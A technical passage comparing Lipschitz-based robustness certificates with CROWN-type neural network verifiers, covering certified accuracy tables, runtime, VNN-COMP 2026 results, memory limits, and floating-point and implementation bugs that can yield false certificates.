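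The loss can be much worse in high dimensions. If d flat pieces of the boundary meet at right angles, a point √d·r from the corner may be certified only to radius r. The method certifies no point in a small cube opposite such a corner. Leino calculated that 79% of the cube's volume is within r of the boundary in two dimensions, but only about 0.25% in ten.

The result is much more favourable for functions that need not be piecewise linear. Leino proved that every decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce is also the boundary of some Lipschitz function for which the certificate covers exactly the robust points. The signed distance to the boundary is such a function. In the toy example, it equals √2 at (2, 2), so it certifies the whole radius. Leino calls the method "complete" in this sense, which is weaker than completeness for a verifier because the designer can choose the function.

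A piecewise-linear network can approximate the smooth arc if it has enough neurons. Leino tested this on artificial two-dimensional data arranged around a right-angled corner. Two hidden neurons were enough to separate the classes robustly, but not to certify all the points. With 20 neurons the trained network certified more points, and with 200 it certified nearly all.

It is unclear how much this matters for real images, because nobody has shown that image classifiers' decision boundaries have many sharp corners near the data, or that gradient descent can learn a good approximation to the distance function in thousands of dimensions. Extra neurons may also round off the corners near training images but leave those near test images sharp. Leino suggests using smooth activation functions that also preserve gradient lengths, but leaves their design to future work. The argument also applies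 less clearly to CROWN's successors. α-CROWN certifies the full √2 at (2, 2) on the original piecewise-linear network, though it needs a separate optimisation for each input.

### Certified accuracy, clean accuracy, and what they can rank

The table below gives certified and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The ℓ2 results other than SOC's come from the GloRo experiments, and the ℓ∞ results are from 2019.

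| Training | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ2, 36/255 | 85.7 | 0 | 31.9 |
| Wong and Kolter's linear bounds | ℓ2, 36/255 | 60.1 | 50.9 | 56.2 |
| GloRo | ℓ2, 36/255 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |
| SOC layers, 24 hours | ℓ2, 36/255 | 76.9 | 66.3 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 24.8 |

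None of the results in the table is the current record, since LipNeXt has improved on earlier ℓ2 results and later training schemes have improved on the ℓ∞ ones. For CROWN-IBP at 8/255, a tighter verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.5 points before it reached the PGD upper bound. The main loss is in clean accuracy, which is only 46%.

Training can trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. For the CROWN-IBP network at 8/255, putting more weight on the ordinary loss raised clean accuracy by 8.5 points to 54.5% and lowered certified accuracy by 2.6 points to 30.5%. A certified accuracy reported alone can therefore hide a large loss of clean accuracy.

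The table's figures of 66.3% for Lipschitz methods and 33.1% for linear relaxation cannot be compared directly, because they are for different perturbation balls and neither ball contains the other. The ℓ2 ball allows a single colour value to change by up to 36 brightness steps, while the ℓ∞ ball allows eight. But the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are over 12 times as far from the centre as the edge of the ℓ2 ball.

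Certified accuracies from differently trained networks can't be used to rank verifiers, even at the same norm and radius. Certified accuracy depends on both the network's robustness and the bound's tightness, and certified training changes both. GloRo's lead over Wong and Kolter's method shows that GloRo trained a better network for ℓ2 certification, but not that its layer-product bound would beat linear bounds on another network. CROWN is far tighter than interval arithmetic on ordinarily trained networks but can be far looser on interval-trained ones.

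Running both verifiers on the same network removes the effect of differences in robustness between networks, but the bound used in training may still have an advantage. Using the same network can also be difficult in practice. For example, Wong and Kolter's training method assumes ReLU activations, so it would need substantial changes to handle the MinMax activations in the best GloRo networks.

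## How do the two compare on large models and in repeated use?

A verifier that takes two minutes per image is usable for ten images but hard to use for ten thousand. The totals in the table are extrapolated from the average times that Chiu and colleagues measured in 2026 for 200 images on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, a Lipschitz-regularised network with about 62,000 ReLU neurons. They hold only if all 10,000 test images would take as long on average and run one after another.

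| Method | Seconds per image | Extrapolated time for 10,000 images | Certified accuracy on 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 139 | 16 days | 6% |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound | 14.3 | 40 hours | 70.5% |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 7.7 | 21 hours | 66.5% |
| Layer-product bound | 1.2 seconds, once | about a second, plus ordinary inference | 47.5% |

With a time limit of 15 seconds per image instead of 150, β-CROWN would take less than two days and lose at most the 6% of images that it certifies. Ten graphics cards would finish any of these jobs in about a tenth of the time, using the same amount of computation.

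### Auditing a test set and certifying live predictions

Whether 21 hours is too long depends on the purpose. An audit measures a model's certified accuracy on a fixed test set, perhaps once before release, and a day of computing is often acceptable for that. A sample of 1,000 images may also be enough, since the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points. Affine-image SDP-CROWN would need about two hours for that sample.

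Live predictions need a new certificate for each input, and it has to arrive with the prediction. A 30-frame-per-second camera leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so a certificate that takes 7.7 seconds is about 230 times too slow. Splitting the frames among 230 machines would still deliver each certificate almost eight seconds late. Brau and colleagues consider even incomplete verifiers too slow for soft real-time systems, which can tolerate an occasional late answer. A Lipschitz certificate needs only the scores the network has already computed.

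An audit can't replace live certificates, because a user can't tell from a certified accuracy of 66.5% whether the next input is provably robust.

Audits can also take a lot of computing time. In one reported by Ladner and colleagues, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. Those runs alone took almost 35 days of computing.

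So many cases were undecided that two of the networks could not be ranked by robustness. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of images undecided. A wider version had 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

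### Running the cheap bound first

An image is certified if either method proves it robust, so the slow verifier only needs to run on images the fast one fails to certify. It can also skip images that the network misclassifies or for which an attack finds an adversarial example.

On ConvLarge, the layer-product bound certifies 47.5% of the images, and another 27.5% are misclassified or broken by PGD. If the same shares hold for the full test set, 2,500 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. For these alone, affine-image SDP-CROWN would need about 5 hours instead of 21, and β-CROWN about 4 days instead of 16, plus the time for the attack. The remaining images are probably harder than average, so methods that use branch and bound may save less time, though β-CROWN's time limit caps its total at 4.3 days.

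The time saved depends on how the network was trained. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the layer-product bound certifies no images, so only the attack reduces the work. The attack leaves 75.5% of the images to verify, which would take affine-image SDP-CROWN about 44 hours instead of 58 for the full set.

Combining the methods can also certify more images than either alone. On the MNIST MLP, the layer-product bound certifies 29% and β-CROWN 39%. Together they certify between 39% and 50.5% (the PGD upper bound), depending on how many images both certify.

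A live system can also run the Lipschitz check first. Predictions that pass can take effect immediately, and the rest go to a slower verifier, a person or a cautious default.

### What CROWN-type verifiers handle at scale

The best public evidence on large networks comes from VNN-COMP 2026, the annual competition for verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which combines the CROWN methods with branch and bound and cutting planes, won both tracks. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, where it proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Vibecheck, which came second with 2,279 points, also optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN.

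Each team chose one of three cloud machines that cost the same. α,β-CROWN ran on one with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and an A10G graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven image benchmarks, with average time limits calculated from each benchmark's total time budget.

| Benchmark | Networks | Average limit (seconds) | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved | Share solved |
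|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet | residual, 3.6 million parameters | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 88.5% |
| Certified training | Kaulen's six convolutional networks | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 63.3% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional, 138 million parameters | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 61.5% |
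| YOLO | simplified object detector | 300 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 91.7% |
| Traffic signs | binarised, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |

The share of cases solved differs from certified accuracy because the cases were selected. For the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the benchmark organisers removed images that plain CROWN could certify, which makes the remaining cases harder than a normal test set. For the transformers, they also removed images that PGD could break. Kaulen deliberately included many cases on which α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out.

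Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 case, though some of those cases allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, with two or three layers and three attention heads, yet over a third of their cases remained unsolved. No verifier proved any case for the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to 1 or −1.

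### Why the competition does not settle the comparison

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on networks they are given. A Lipschitz certificate usually needs a network trained for it, and under the rules, entrants cannot retrain the networks. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions a global Lipschitz bound.

The scoring also doesn't reward the main advantage of a Lipschitz bound, which is speed. A proof earns the same points whether it takes a hundredth of a second or 99 seconds, as long as it finishes within the time limit. The competition runs each case separately, so a tool gains no extra points for a constant it could compute once and reuse for thousands of inputs. Most of the image benchmarks use ℓ∞ perturbations, for which the layer-product bound is usually loose.

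α,β-CROWN's win is therefore good evidence about its rank among general-purpose verifiers, though its team proposed several of the benchmarks, including the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer ones. It doesn't show how many images a Lipschitz method could certify on a network designed for it.

### Memory and architecture

Storing the coefficients of CROWN's backward passes can take far more memory than storing the network. In VGG-16, the first convolutional layer has 3.2 million neurons and the last has about 100,000. Running the backward passes for all the neurons in the last layer at once would require storing up to 3.2 million coefficients per neuron, or 1.3 terabytes in total in single precision. The winning entry's graphics card has 24 gigabytes, so a verifier has to process neurons in batches or skip those that are certainly on or off, which is easier if an attacker can change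 only a few pixels.

A Lipschitz certificate needs little memory beyond that of an ordinary forward pass. Even with 1,000 classes, the 499,500 pairwise constants take only 2 megabytes. Certification is therefore practical for very large networks, such as LipNeXt's models with one to two billion parameters, but only if their layers are designed to have small Lipschitz constants.

Some of those designs slow down inference. BRO layers need Fourier transforms for every input. SOC layers apply the exponential of a convolution as a truncated series. Brau and colleagues note that the network therefore can't store the constrained weights and has to evaluate the series again each time it runs.

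Transformers are difficult for both methods. Dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, and layer normalisation can amplify changes without limit as the variance within a token shrinks. Researchers have built transformers from Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. CROWN can bound standard attention within a small ball, but the competition's transformers are tiny and use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation.

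### Properties other than a norm ball

CROWN-type verifiers can prove many properties that don't involve a norm ball. They accept a separate range for each input and linear conditions on the outputs. In VNN-COMP, these properties include safe turn advice for every aircraft position in a region, and correct classification of every point in a box that contains the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases.

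Adding layers to the network further extends the range of problems a verifier can handle. One benchmark places an image generator in front of a digit classifier, so that a small box of generator inputs represents many sheared versions of a digit. Another adds layers that calculate how far a predicted plan for a power grid violates physical constraints. The verifier treats the original network and the added layers as one larger network.

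A global Lipschitz constant is much less flexible than CROWN. To cover a long, thin box of inputs, it needs a ball at least as wide as the box's longest side, which also allows large changes to all the other inputs. It can't prove monotonicity, meaning that an output rises whenever an input rises, because it limits the size of a slope but not its sign. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 monotonicity cases for the aircraft networks by finding counterexamples.

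Lipschitz certificates also extend to other measures of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier by Abad Rocamora and colleagues whose certified radius is counted in edits to the text, and it still needs only one forward pass.

### When the program is wrong

The theorems behind both methods assume exact arithmetic, but the programs that implement them usually round numbers and can contain bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the original GloRo software issue false certificates.

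One flaw is in its power iteration, which rescales a vector by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are so small that the vector's length is well below 10⁻⁹, the added number dominates and the estimated spectral norm is too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this to produce the false certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's predictions essentially unchanged. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images that the software had certified, fewer than Brau and colleagues' summary suggests.

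A second bug certifies at every radius any input whose output scores are all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero. The third flaw comes from rounding alone, because when the weights are near the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, about 10⁻³⁸, the computed constants become zero and the software certifies everything.

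Even without a bug, power iteration underestimates a matrix's spectral norm if it stops early, and it may never reach the correct value if the random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction the matrix stretches most.

### A formally verified Lipschitz certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. Here the specification is that every certified output is robust at the stated radius. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

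The certifier uses Gram iteration to get a safe bound on a spectral norm. It repeatedly replaces the weight matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values each time. After n rounds, it takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and then the 2ⁿ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound. The bound gets tighter with more rounds because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others.

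The first layer of the toy network has a spectral norm of 1.8478. Gram iteration gives 2 before any rounds, 1.861 after one and 1.8480 after two. Power iteration on the same matrix started at 1 and rose towards the exact value.

The certifier avoids rounding errors by computing with exact fractions. These would soon become enormous, so it rescales the matrix in each round and truncates the entries to 16 decimal places. It then bounds the truncation error and adds that bound to the result. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches them from above.

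The table shows results for three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with the GloRo method. The last column gives the certified accuracy that the original GloRo software reports for the same networks.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Hidden neurons | Time to compute the constants | Clean accuracy | Verified certifier | GloRo software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% |
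| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 1,536 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% |

The safe bounds lose at most 0.22 percentage points of certified accuracy. Their main drawback is the time needed to compute the constants, which was 19 hours on a laptop for CIFAR-10. This is close to the extrapolated 21 hours for one affine-image SDP-CROWN audit, though that figure is for a different network and machine. But the same constants can be used for every later input and radius, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing the data.

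The CIFAR-10 result is far below the 78.1% that Tobler and colleagues cite as the best from unverified Lipschitz methods at that radius. Most of the gap arises because the certifier supports only dense ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues say that biases would be straightforward to add, while convolutions need further work.

The proof also assumes that the network computes its scores in exact arithmetic, while a deployed network uses floating point, which rounds. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so a network with very large internal values can lose a signal that it would use in exact arithmetic. A certificate that is correct for the exact network may then be wrong for the deployed one.

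### Checks on CROWN-type verifiers

CROWN-type verifiers have the same problem with rounding. If the exact lower bound on a margin is slightly negative, rounding can make the computed one positive. Requiring the bound to exceed a small threshold reduces this risk, but only a limit on the total rounding error removes it. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP, accounts for floating-point error, but only when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN supports 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, but its description mentions no such guarantee. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions a formal proof that the tool's own code is correct.

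The competition tests soundness indirectly, by checking counterexamples. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2026 they stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside the allowed region. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but doesn't count against a tool that reported the property as proved.

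A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's ten penalties on other benchmarks are a reason to doubt its transformer proofs, but the transformer benchmark can't settle the question because its designers had removed the cases that PGD could break.

Two other benchmarks test soundness more directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all 100 cases. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 cases and received a penalty on the remaining one. The published penalty count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so the penalty doesn't show that α,β-CROWN produced a false proof.

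In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This checker could be much simpler than the verifier, so its code would be easier to prove correct.
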